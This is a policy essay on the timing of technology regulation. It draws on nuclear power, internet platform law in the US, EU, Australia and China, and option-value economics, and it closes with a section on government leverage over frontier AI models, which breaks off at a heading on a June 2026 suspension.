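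Regulation is partly to blame for the high cost of nuclear power. After inflation, the cost of building an American reactor more than doubled between the late 1960s and the 1980s. Regulators changed many requirements after a fire at an Alabama plant in 1975 and again after Three Mile Island, when about 50 reactors were under construction. Builders had to redesign and sometimes replace work they had already finished. But Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT found in 2020 that safety rules explained only part of the increase, and that low productivity on building sites also contributed. South Korea licensed its reactors too, but kept building similar designs, and its costs fell.

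Much of the extra cost therefore came from changing the rules halfway through construction, not from having them at the start. These changes may also have led to deaths. American coal plants caused about seven deaths for every terawatt-hour of electricity in 2010, and a large reactor produces almost eight terawatt-hours a year. At that rate, each reactor that a utility cancelled in favour of coal would have led to about 56 deaths a year. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, though many of them would not have replaced coal because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had expected.

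## Did waiting cost governments their leverage over the internet?

The United States licensed nuclear reactors from the start, but it decided just as early to leave the internet mostly alone. In 1995 about one in seven American adults had been online. In February 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which a website or internet provider isn't legally the publisher of what its users post. Someone defamed in an online forum can therefore usually sue the author of the message, but not the company that runs the forum.

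Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York ruling that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. The ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all, and Section 230 removed that risk. The law also commits the United States to an internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". In 1997 a federal appeals court extended the law's protection to companies that knew about a harmful post and left it up.

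The White House published its own policy for online commerce that July. Under the policy, private companies would lead and governments would encourage self-regulation. President Clinton told federal agencies to follow these principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). Simon calls this "an extraordinary turnabout" from less than five years earlier, when Al Gore had wanted the federal government to build the new high-capacity networks and hand them to industry later.

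The White House hurried because it thought delay would make its goals harder to achieve, which is also a reason people now give for regulating AI early. It wanted to stop other governments' taxes, licensing rules and censorship of online business "before they take root". It also wanted countries to agree not to charge tariffs on digital products before any industry had an interest in defending such tariffs. Members of the World Trade Organization accepted a temporary ban on these tariffs in 1998 and kept renewing it for more than 25 years.

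Section 230 has also lasted. Congress has narrowed it substantially only once, in 2018, to let people sue over sex trafficking. Thousands of companies designed their services around the law, so it became entrenched along with the industry, as the airline rules of 1938 had.

Europe's record suggests that these American decisions don't explain everything. The EU adopted a general privacy law in 1995, before most Europeans had heard of the web. In 2000 it gave websites weaker liability protection than Section 230 did, which they lose if they know about illegal content and don't remove it. American platforms still came to dominate Europe. Section 230 may have helped them, since they had developed under American law, but an early privacy law in their second-largest market didn't stop them from building businesses on personal data.

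That early law had weak penalties. When the British regulator fined Facebook in 2018 for failing to protect users' data, the law capped the fine at £500,000, about six minutes of the company's revenue.

### Privacy

When the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the EU's 1995 data protection law in May 2018, hundreds of companies were already tracking people across the web. The GDPR requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and regulators can fine them up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover if they break the rules.

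Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 popular websites and the companies that supplied them with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. The market became 17% more concentrated because websites were more likely to keep Google and Facebook than smaller suppliers. If a site drops four of its five suppliers and keeps Google, Google's share rises even though it gains no business.

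Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, though an effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The GDPR probably changed websites' behaviour most where their operators expected enforcement.

Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz used records from a company that tracked visitors to travel websites. After the GDPR, the company could observe 12.5% fewer people, but it could track the remaining people for longer. Many of those who opted out had probably been deleting their cookies, the small files that identify a browser, so each had looked like a series of new visitors. Advertisers paid more to reach the remaining people, which made up for part of the lost revenue.

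The GDPR may have hurt new companies more. Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Most of the apps that left had few users. But developers rarely know in advance which app will succeed, so some of the apps that were never released would probably have become popular. The estimates are uncertain because the store is global, which left no unaffected apps for comparison, and because Google was changing its own rules in the same period.

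The same law might not have worked better ten years earlier. There would have been less tracking to undo, but the industry paying to comply would have had more small companies.

Jurisdiction limited enforcement more than users' dependence did. Under the GDPR, the privacy regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads cases against it. For Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok, that country is Ireland. On the day the law took effect in May 2018, campaigners complained that Meta forced Facebook and Instagram users to accept personalised advertising. The Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million in January 2023, after regulators in other countries overruled its more lenient draft decision. Meta then tried a different legal justification, and in November 2023 it began asking users to accept the advertising or pay a monthly fee.

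### Europe's rules for gatekeepers

The EU's older tool against large platforms was competition law, which is slow. The European Commission opened a formal case in 2015 over the terms on which Google let phone makers use its Android operating system, and fined the company in 2018. The case ended in July 2026, eleven years after it opened, when the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion (*Google Android*, 2026).

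The Digital Markets Act (DMA) was meant to be faster. It gives the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, a list of duties in advance, so the Commission doesn't have to prove each time that a practice harms competition. Gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024. That month the Commission began investigating whether Google favoured its own services in search results and stopped app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission reached its decisions 28 months later, on 23 July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

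Google's €890 million fine under the Digital Markets Act was about one day's revenue for its parent company. The Commission had fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). The threat of further penalties probably matters more than these fines. Google had 60 days to comply or risk payments of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover, and it had already begun testing changes to its search results.

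Gatekeepers have changed a good deal in two years. The European Commission's *DMA Review* lists rival app stores on iPhones, a messaging service that can exchange messages with WhatsApp, and about 40 outside developers who help users move their data. The Commission was assessing its own law, but it acknowledged complaints that gatekeepers sidestep their duties. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, agrees that people have more choice but thinks gatekeepers circumvent the rules too often.

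The best evidence about users comes from choice screens, which ask people to pick a web browser instead of keeping the one that came with their phone. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compares daily use of Firefox in the 27 EU countries with that in 43 other countries, before and after the DMA. The table converts its estimates into percentages.

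| Time since the rule began | Extra Firefox use on iPhones and iPads | Extra Firefox use on Android |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 12% | 0% |
| Sixth month | 55% | 1% |
| Twelfth month | 77% | 3% |
| Fifteenth month onwards | 113% | 12% |

Google showed the screen mainly on new phones, so the effect on Android built up slowly, as it did with car safety standards. Apple showed the screen to people who already owned its devices, and Apple's results indicate that software rules can work faster. An update can reach most existing devices within months, so a late rule can take effect quickly if the government insists on such an update.

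These gains started from a small base. Over the four years of the study, Firefox averaged fewer than 900,000 daily users on Apple's devices in the EU, which has about 450 million people. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the researchers. The researchers also cite a study by Pape and Rossi that found rival mapping services gained little traffic when Google changed its search results to comply with the DMA.

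Lack of knowledge has slowed the Commission too. The DMA required Google to share search data with competitors from March 2024, but Google decided what to offer and how to anonymize it. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that several features of Google's offer made it ineffective. The Commission therefore had to set the details itself, and Google must start sharing on the new terms in January 2027, almost three years after the duty began. The Commission also ordered Google to give other companies' AI assistants the same access to Android as its own, with changes reaching users from July 2027.

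The companies' home government is another constraint. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports that the Commission fined Google while Washington was preparing new trade measures. But a trade war could cost Europe far more than any fine would bring in.

### The American cases against Google and Meta

The US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The company had paid phone makers, browser developers and mobile networks to make its search engine the default. These payments totaled more than $26 billion in 2021.

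The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement. Judge Mehta refused both requests in September 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) gives his reasons. Google hadn't used Chrome to impose its illegal restrictions, so he concluded that a forced sale went too far. He also concluded that ending the payments would probably cause "crippling" harm to some of the companies that received them. Mozilla, for example, gets most of its revenue from Google, so a ban intended to help Google's competitors could have destroyed one of the few independent browsers.

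Of the internet decisions discussed here, this is the clearest case of dependence weakening a government. A ban would have done much less damage before Google's partners built their budgets around its money.

Mehta did ban exclusive contracts, and he ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and sell them search results for six years. MLex quotes him as "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if these measures don't restore competition. He was also cautious because generative AI had changed the market during the case. No witness at the first trial had described it as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did.

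Both sides have appealed. *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the government wants the decision on payments reversed. The states that joined the case argue that without a ban on paying to be the default, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (*States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Law360). In October 2026 Google asked the court to throw out the monopoly ruling (*Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, MediaPost, 2026). Both sides had asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (*DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, Law360).

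The case against Meta failed for almost the opposite reason. In 2012 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to buy Instagram, which had 13 employees, for $1 billion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated and let the purchase go ahead, and in 2014 it let Facebook buy WhatsApp too. In December 2020 it sued to undo both purchases. Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly now, whether or not it had held one before. He found that the FTC couldn't do so because people treated TikTok and YouTube as substitutes for Meta's apps.

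Delay reduced the government's leverage over Meta. Blocking the Instagram purchase in 2012 would have kept two companies separate, while undoing it now would mean dividing a service that billions of people use. But the FTC lost its case because users had found alternatives. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the agency has asked an appeals court to revive it. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's. If that is right, the market the FTC wanted to protect has mostly disappeared.

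Another federal judge has refused to break up Google's advertising technology business. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failures in three attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. The government also failed to break up AT&T in 1956 but succeeded in 1984, so these defeats may not be final.

### Net neutrality

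Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some websites or charging them for priority. In the United States the argument has mostly been about whether the FCC may treat broadband companies as common carriers, as it treats telephone companies.

| Year | Decision | Federal rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | The FCC banned blocking and unreasonable discrimination | Yes |
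| 2014 | An appeals court struck down most of the rules | Mostly no |
| 2015 | The FCC classified broadband as a common-carrier service and adopted stronger rules | Yes |
| 2017 | The FCC voted to repeal them, with effect from June 2018 | No |
| 2024 | The FCC voted to restore them, but a court suspended them before they took effect | No |
| 2025 | An appeals court ruled that the FCC had no authority to impose them | No |

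Broadband became steadily more important to Americans over these 15 years, but elections and court decisions repeatedly put the rules in place and removed them. The 2015 rules took effect within four months of the FCC's vote, and providers had no trouble obeying them.

The FCC lacked secure legal authority because it was relying on a telephone law from 1934, an example of what Ramzanali and Lenhart call regulatory debt. Courts had let the agency choose between two readings of that law, so it could switch whenever the presidency changed parties. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws, and in January 2025 the appeals court decided the question itself. Congress could settle the matter by redefining one service. The Senate voted to restore the rules in 2018 and the House did in 2019, but neither chamber took up the other's bill.

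States recovered some of the leverage that the federal government lost. When the FCC gave up its authority over broadband, it also gave up most of its power to stop states from regulating it. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and the broadband industry failed to overturn it.

It is unclear how much the lack of federal rules has harmed users. Supporters of the rules predicted widespread blocking after 2018, but it didn't happen. Mobile networks did slow down video, though some had started while the federal rules were in force. Providers may have behaved well because California was monitoring them, or because they expected the federal rules to return.

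### Children's accounts

Most social media companies set their minimum age at 13 because of a 1998 American law that required websites to get parents' consent before collecting personal data from younger children. But a general website was responsible only if it actually knew a user's age, so companies asked for a date of birth and accepted the answer. Australia's online safety regulator found that about four in five children aged 8 to 12 had used social media in 2024, often through a parent's account. Like the steamboat law of 1838, this early rule involved very little checking.

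Australia raised the minimum age for social media accounts to 16 on 10 December 2025. Its law applies to ten services, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. They must take reasonable steps to stop younger people from having accounts, and courts can fine them up to A$49.5 million if they don't. Children and parents face no penalty.

By mid-January 2026 the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia had only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts, including some they no longer used. The account total is therefore a poor measure of how many children stopped using social media.

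Teenagers immediately began evading the restrictions by claiming to be older, having an older relative pass the face scan, or keeping accounts that the companies had failed to identify. Software that estimates age from a photograph is often wrong by a year or two, so a strict setting will lock out some 17-year-olds and a lenient one will admit some 14-year-olds. Britain had a similar experience when it required age checks for pornography and other harmful material in July 2025. Proton, whose software can make a user appear to be in another country, reported that British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400%.

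More than twenty years after Facebook began, the Australian government therefore had strong leverage over foreign companies, which closed millions of accounts in about five weeks. It had less leverage over teenagers, which fits Parson's observation that harms are hard to control if they depend on how a great many people use a technology.

American families have turned to the courts. Section 230 protects companies from claims over what users post, so the families have sued over the design of the services, including features that encourage endless scrolling. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta is appealing a Los Angeles jury's finding that it was to blame for social media addiction. If such verdicts survive, juries will have weakened a 30-year-old protection without action by Congress.

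### China's controlled network

On 1 February 1996, a week before Section 230 became law, China's government ordered that all internet traffic to and from other countries pass through gateways run by the telecommunications ministry. It later required websites to have licences, and it has blocked Facebook and Twitter since 2009.

China's government kept this control as the internet became infrastructure. The country had about a billion internet users in late 2020. That November, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares worth more than $34 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. They opened a case against its affiliate Alibaba in December and fined it 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) less than four months later, whereas the EU's Android case took eleven years.

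Even China's government had trouble controlling what users did. In 2019 it limited children to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues examined more than 7 billion hours of Chinese playing time and found no sign that heavy gaming had become less common. They couldn't separate children from adults, so they may have missed an effect on children. In 2021 the government cut the limit to three hours in a normal week.

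Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value in 2021, partly because of the government's campaign against them and partly because of worries about the wider economy. The government later eased the campaign to win back investors. The harm to freedom was much greater. The same gateways and licences let officials censor the news and identify their critics. After riots in 2009, officials cut off most internet access in the region of Xinjiang for about ten months.

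China had early control and a government that no independent court or election could restrain, so we can't tell from its record how much the timing mattered. Russia, which left its internet fairly open until about 2012, offers a rough comparison. In 2018 its regulator tried to block the messaging service Telegram. It blocked millions of addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, which disrupted unrelated businesses but didn't stop Telegram. The regulator gave up in 2020. Meanwhile, a 2019 law required internet providers to install filtering equipment under state control, and in March 2022 Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram. Starting late made control slower and clumsier, but it didn't prevent a determined government from gaining it.

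### Too embedded to govern, or left alone?

American privacy policy is the best evidence that governments chose not to act. In 1997 the White House promised to reconsider self-regulation if it failed to protect privacy. In May 2000 the FTC reported that only 20% of a sample of busy websites even partly followed all four of its basic privacy principles, and it voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. Congress could have acted then, when Facebook didn't exist and Google had barely begun to sell advertising, but the proposal lacked political support. The FTC's next chairman dropped the request in 2001, and Congress has never passed a general privacy law.

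Apple later showed that the tracking industry could still be changed. In April 2021 it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most users refused, and Meta expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Apple could do this because it controlled the phones and didn't need to win a vote or a court case. A government could have required the same prompt, although it would have faced lawsuits that Apple did not.

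The view that platforms are too embedded to govern is stronger for market structure, as Mehta's decision on Google's payments shows. Disputes in which a platform could withdraw part of its service also support this view. A platform that serves a country from abroad has little sunk investment there, unlike a water company. When Australia prepared to make platforms pay for news in February 2021, Facebook blocked news for Australian users, and the government softened the law within about a week. Canada passed a similar law in 2023 and refused to back down. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there, while Google agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year.

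The difference probably lies in what each company stood to lose. News was a small part of Facebook, so Meta could drop it and keep its Canadian users, whereas a search engine is noticeably worse without news. No large platform left Australia over the age limit, because leaving would have meant losing adult users as well as teenagers.

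## When is it better to wait, and can early rules keep later choices open?

Late rules for internet platforms achieved enough that waiting can be sensible. The decision depends on what a government will learn in the meantime and what it will still be able to undo. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out the basic logic for land that a society could develop permanently or keep wild.

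Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a valley. In its first ten years the dam would bring benefits worth $3 million. After that, it has an even chance of bringing another $30 million or, if the valley turns out to contain something precious, of costing $20 million. Waiting ten years is worth $15 million, half of $30 million, because by then the government will know whether the valley is precious and can cancel the dam if it is. A planner who overlooks the option to cancel will build now. The later effects average a gain of $5 million, so building now is worth $8 million, while a firm plan to build in ten years is worth only $5 million.

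Being free to decide later is worth $10 million more than a fixed plan to build later, and this difference is called option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that option value is never negative and that a company deciding when to build a factory faces the same calculation.

Waiting has option value only if somebody learns something in the meantime, a condition the OECD includes in its account. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Information about a technology often arrives only if people use it. For example, doctors can't discover a drug's rare side effects if no patient takes it. But wide use doesn't guarantee knowledge, as the decades of industry-funded research on leaded petrol show.

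### A worked example

Suppose a technology is harmful with probability *p*. Regulating it now costs 10 and prevents all the harm. Waiting costs nothing if the technology is harmless. If it is harmful, it causes harm valued at 15 before the government discovers the problem, and controlling it then costs 30 because so many users depend on it. Waiting therefore costs 45*p* on average, so early regulation is cheaper when *p* is above 10/45, or about 0.22.

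A third option is a provisional rule that costs 2 and cuts the cost of late control from 30 to 10. It might make companies keep records or design products that engineers can easily alter. It doesn't prevent the first 15 of harm, so its average cost is 2 + 25*p*. That is less than the cost of waiting when *p* is above 0.10, and less than the cost of regulating now when *p* is below 0.32. At a probability of 0.20, regulating now costs 10, waiting costs 9 and the provisional rule costs 7.

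Irreversible harm changes these thresholds. Late control can stop new harm but can't repair harm already done, so the figure of 15 becomes larger.

| Harm before late control | Regulating now beats waiting when *p* is above | The provisional rule is the best of the three when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.22 | 0.10 to 0.32 |
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| 70 | 0.10 | Never |
| 200 | 0.04 | Never |

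A provisional rule that only lowers the cost of later control is of little use if most of the harm happens before that control begins. In that case, the rule must also limit the harm, for example by restricting who may use the technology. Suppose such a rule costs 4, halves a harm of 70 and still cuts the cost of late control to 10. It is then the best choice when *p* is between about 0.07 and 0.13.

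### When the rule itself is hard to undo

Regulation can also require spending that can't be recovered. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) gives the example of a $2 billion policy that would end a source of pollution. Each ton of pollution does $20 of harm a year, but in ten years the harm will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The policy's expected benefits are $2.5 billion, so under an ordinary cost–benefit analysis the government should adopt it at once. But waiting ten years is slightly better, because there is an even chance that the harm will fall to $10 and the government won't need to spend the money.

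| Change to Pindyck's example | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | $87 million |
| The pollution disappears at 1% a year instead of 2% | Act now | $162 million |
| The government can recover 90% of the cost by reversing the policy | Act now | $98 million |
| The future harm per ton is $0 or $40 | Wait | $506 million |

The last result is surprising because people often treat greater uncertainty as a reason for precaution. In Pindyck's example, greater uncertainty favors waiting only because adopting the policy now would be a bigger waste if the harm proved to be zero. If the harm proves high, the government will act in ten years anyway. This reasoning fails if the harm done during those ten years could be catastrophic.

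The economist Charles Sims notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility are often stronger reasons to wait than irreversible damage is to act. Governments should therefore be more willing to adopt a rule early if they can easily repeal it. Many early rules are hard to repeal, as the American airline rules of 1938 were.

### Letting a technology spread gradually

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies similar reasoning to generative AI. In its model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that have switched can't go back.

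Acemoglu and Lensman started with a 20% chance that a disaster would eventually happen, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. They assumed that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without one therefore lowers the estimated chance slightly, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years.

The best policy in this model lets the least dangerous industries adopt the new technology first. The last industries adopt it after about 40 years if it raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. A better technology should spread more slowly because its potential for harm grows with its abilities, and because a few years' delay loses only a small share of such large future benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman's 2024 journal version limits this result to technologies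 that could do a great deal of damage.

These figures are illustrative, and they depend on the doubtful assumption that a disaster arrives at the same rate however many industries use the technology. In the model, people therefore learn nothing more from wider use. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or increase the danger. They also leave out safeguards against misuse, which could make faster adoption better.

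The conclusion about companies is more robust. A company that pays for only part of the damage it might cause will adopt the technology too soon. A tax could correct this, but the right tax differs between industries, and governments rarely know enough to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler rule, which they call a regulatory sandbox, that bans the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date and leaves the others alone. They prove that some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation, as long as companies in every industry pay for less than the full damage. The government still has to know which industries are the most dangerous.

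### Collingridge's remedies

Collingridge put more weight on making mistakes easy to correct than on regulating early. In the worked example, that means reducing the cost of late control, which is 30. If better design cut it to 10 at no extra expense, the threshold for acting early would rise from 0.22 to 0.40, and a government could safely leave many more technologies alone. Spain's railways are doing something like this by installing sleepers that can hold rails at either gauge.

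Genus and Stirling describe several of Collingridge's other remedies. He argued that society should keep a range of technologies available so that it never relies on just one, and should prefer options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a mistake would cost to correct. He also favoured technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and lose little compared with having chosen correctly. Genus and Stirling infer that governments should avoid subsidies and tax breaks that favour a single design.

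These remedies drew on the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of incrementalism, in which governments make small changes and the people affected keep pushing for adjustments. Collingridge's view that society should avoid any decision it can't take incrementally is too strict. Sweden had to move all its traffic to the right side of the road at once, and small power stations used to produce much more expensive electricity than large ones.

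Collingridge also wanted groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto. This might prevent some bad commitments, but an incumbent could also veto the correction of a mistake that benefits it. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence.

### Threats instead of rules

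An agency that wants to keep its options open can warn companies without adopting a binding rule. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends such threats in fast-changing industries, where the facts are unclear and a formal rule might soon be wrong, but thinks they are much harder to justify in mature industries.

Brito (2014) objected that agencies often use informal statements to avoid review, and that some of the threats Wu defends are unenforceable. A company that gives in to such a threat may never find out whether the agency had the power to carry it out. Chicago's gas companies, for example, cut their prices under a law that a court later struck down.

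Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, offers a different criticism, that threats can become weak permanent policy. In 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft policy on medical software. It never finalized the policy and withdrew it in 2005. Computers had changed enormously by then, and Cortez argues that the FDA's tentative approach had become outdated and counterproductive. Agencies tend to leave such a policy alone until a tragedy or another massive failure revives interest in it.

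Cortez contrasts this with the FCC, which announced four principles for internet access in 2005 and turned them into its first binding net neutrality rules in 2010. But the FCC's approach was not a clear success either. A court ruled that the agency lacked the authority to enforce the principles against the cable company Comcast, and most of the binding rules later failed in court too. Replacing a threat with a rule doesn't help an agency that lacks secure authority to make the rule.

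The FDA's experience suggests that an agency should decide in advance when it will replace or withdraw its guidance. It doesn't prove that a binding rule would have been better, since a rule written in 1987 for the software in hospital machines would probably have become outdated too. Cortez recommends using threats only briefly, before legally binding action, and suggests that agencies worried about acting too soon could experiment with the timing of their rules.

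Cortez reports in *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* that the agency had treated medical software largely like physical devices since the 1980s. Cortez describes the FDA's later, more ambitious plans to check companies more than individual products, and to do more of the checking after a product is on sale. The agency began a trial with nine companies in 2017 and ended it in 2022, after concluding that it would need new powers from Congress to make the approach work.

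### Expiry dates, reports and thresholds

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. In theory this forces them to reconsider the rule using what they have learned, but they often just renew it. In 1998 Congress banned taxes on internet access for three years. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

Congress has also set a time limit on waiting to regulate. In 2004 it barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making most safety rules for space passengers for eight years, so that companies could gain experience first. By the end of 2012 American companies had flown no paying passengers into space, so there was little experience to learn from. Congress has repeatedly extended the ban, most recently until 2028. The ban would have served its purpose better if it had expired after a certain number of flights instead of on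 a set date.

Sunset clauses work better when somebody has uncovered new facts. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, Congress gave investigators temporary powers that it later renewed several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. Opponents might have won anyway, but the deadline forced the programme's supporters to find the votes to continue it.

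Reporting duties can produce such facts routinely. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to publish how much of several hundred toxic chemicals they release. The law didn't limit releases, yet reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half in little more than a decade. Other pollution laws account for some of that drop. Companies also had a reason to under-report, and Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton found in 2006 that air monitors didn't always confirm the reductions companies claimed. A reporting duty is much more useful if officials can check the reports.

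A threshold can delay a strict rule until a company is large enough to matter. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a platform normally becomes a gatekeeper if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and its owner either is worth at least €75 billion or meets a revenue test. When the travel site Booking.com reached the thresholds in 2024, the European Commission made it a gatekeeper within months, without a new law. Thresholds also spare small companies the costs that many app developers faced under Europe's privacy law.

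Thresholds fail if companies can get them raised or grow past them too quickly. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress set stricter rules for American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, lobbied against the threshold, and in 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, though regulators could still apply some rules to smaller banks. Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the weaker rules had contributed to the collapse, and that long transition periods had delayed closer supervision of the bank as it grew.

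Temporary bans have worked best in scientific research. In 2014, the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding in 2017 with a new review procedure. Starting in 1979, it had also relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA as scientists became more confident that the work was safe. A government would find it much harder to pause a product that it didn't fund and that millions of people had already bought.

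### The case against pre-emptive control

The policy analyst Adam Thierer opposes most early control, even when it is provisional. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which also favours restraint, cites Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) for the warning that innovation suffers when policy follows "fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios." People discover what a technology is good for, and what is wrong with it, by using it. Nobody can count the products that a permit system prevented, so regulators tend to underestimate the loss. Thierer prefers to deal with harms as they appear, using existing laws and the courts.

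Delays in getting permission can be a problem. According to Democracy Journal's *Fewer, Faster, Smarter*, by the time the FAA let Amazon test its delivery drones, the company had already moved on to newer designs. The FAA approved a newer model the following month, in April 2015, but only after Amazon had complained to Congress.

In terms of the worked example, Thierer in effect argues that *p* is usually small and that early regulation costs more than 10. If it cost 20, a government should act early only when *p* was above 0.44. The disagreement is about facts, so the answer will differ between technologies. Even Thierer accepts some precaution when harm is both irreversible and catastrophic.

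Learning by use also works less well if companies don't pay for the harm they cause, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Courts can make them pay only if victims can prove who injured them. No parent in 1950 could have shown that leaded petrol, let alone one company's petrol, had lowered their child's IQ.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* proposes a compromise for cases where waiting could bring serious harm. Governments would adopt controls before they know exactly which ones they need, and would design them so that officials could later tighten, loosen or redirect them. Technical experts would have to make more of the decisions about which technologies and uses the law covers, and elected legislators fewer. The article concedes that this raises problems of democratic legitimacy and of how companies could challenge a decision.

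## What leverage do governments still have over frontier AI?

By late 2026 many businesses would have struggled without frontier AI, but few of them depended on one particular model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had deployed Fable 5, then three days old, to hundreds of millions of people. It was also announcing deals with large technology contractors. Tata Consultancy Services would give Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and DXC would build Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. These figures may overstate how much people depended on the models, since sellers have reason to choose impressive ones and people with access to a model may hardly use it.

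By Herrera's test, AI is infrastructure if replacing it would cause serious disruption. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives some idea of what replacement involves. It advised businesses that had lost access to Fable to look for connections to the model in sales platforms, customer services and code management tools, some of which might pick up the newest model automatically. They could send the same requests to an older model, but first had to check that it met their promises to customers and any industry rules.

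The cost of losing an AI model depends on the next best one available. Suppose a software team produces work worth $100,000 a month without AI, $130,000 with an older model and $135,000 with the newest. Suspending the newest model would cost the team $5,000 a month, because it could go back to the older one, while banning all AI models would cost it $35,000. A government can therefore keep considerable leverage over each new model even when banning AI altogether has become very expensive.

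The American military likewise relies on frontier AI but is willing to switch suppliers. The Maven targeting system was reportedly running Claude when the American war with Iran began in February 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). Yet the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" that same year. The company had refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The department evidently thought it could manage with other suppliers.

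How much control a government has also depends on which part of an AI system it wants to control.

| Part of the system | What users can do if they lose their supplier | Who can cut them off |
|---|---|---|
| A model on its developer's servers | Switch to another model, often within days | The developer, or a government that can give it orders |
| An open-weight model | Keep running the copy they have | Nobody, if they run it on their own machines |
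| Advanced chips | Keep using old chips, but fall behind | The few countries that design and make them |
| A data centre | Rent computing elsewhere, if any is free | Its owner or its power supplier |
| A service built on a model | Switch, but slowly if much of their work runs through it | The company that runs the service |

### The June 2026 suspension

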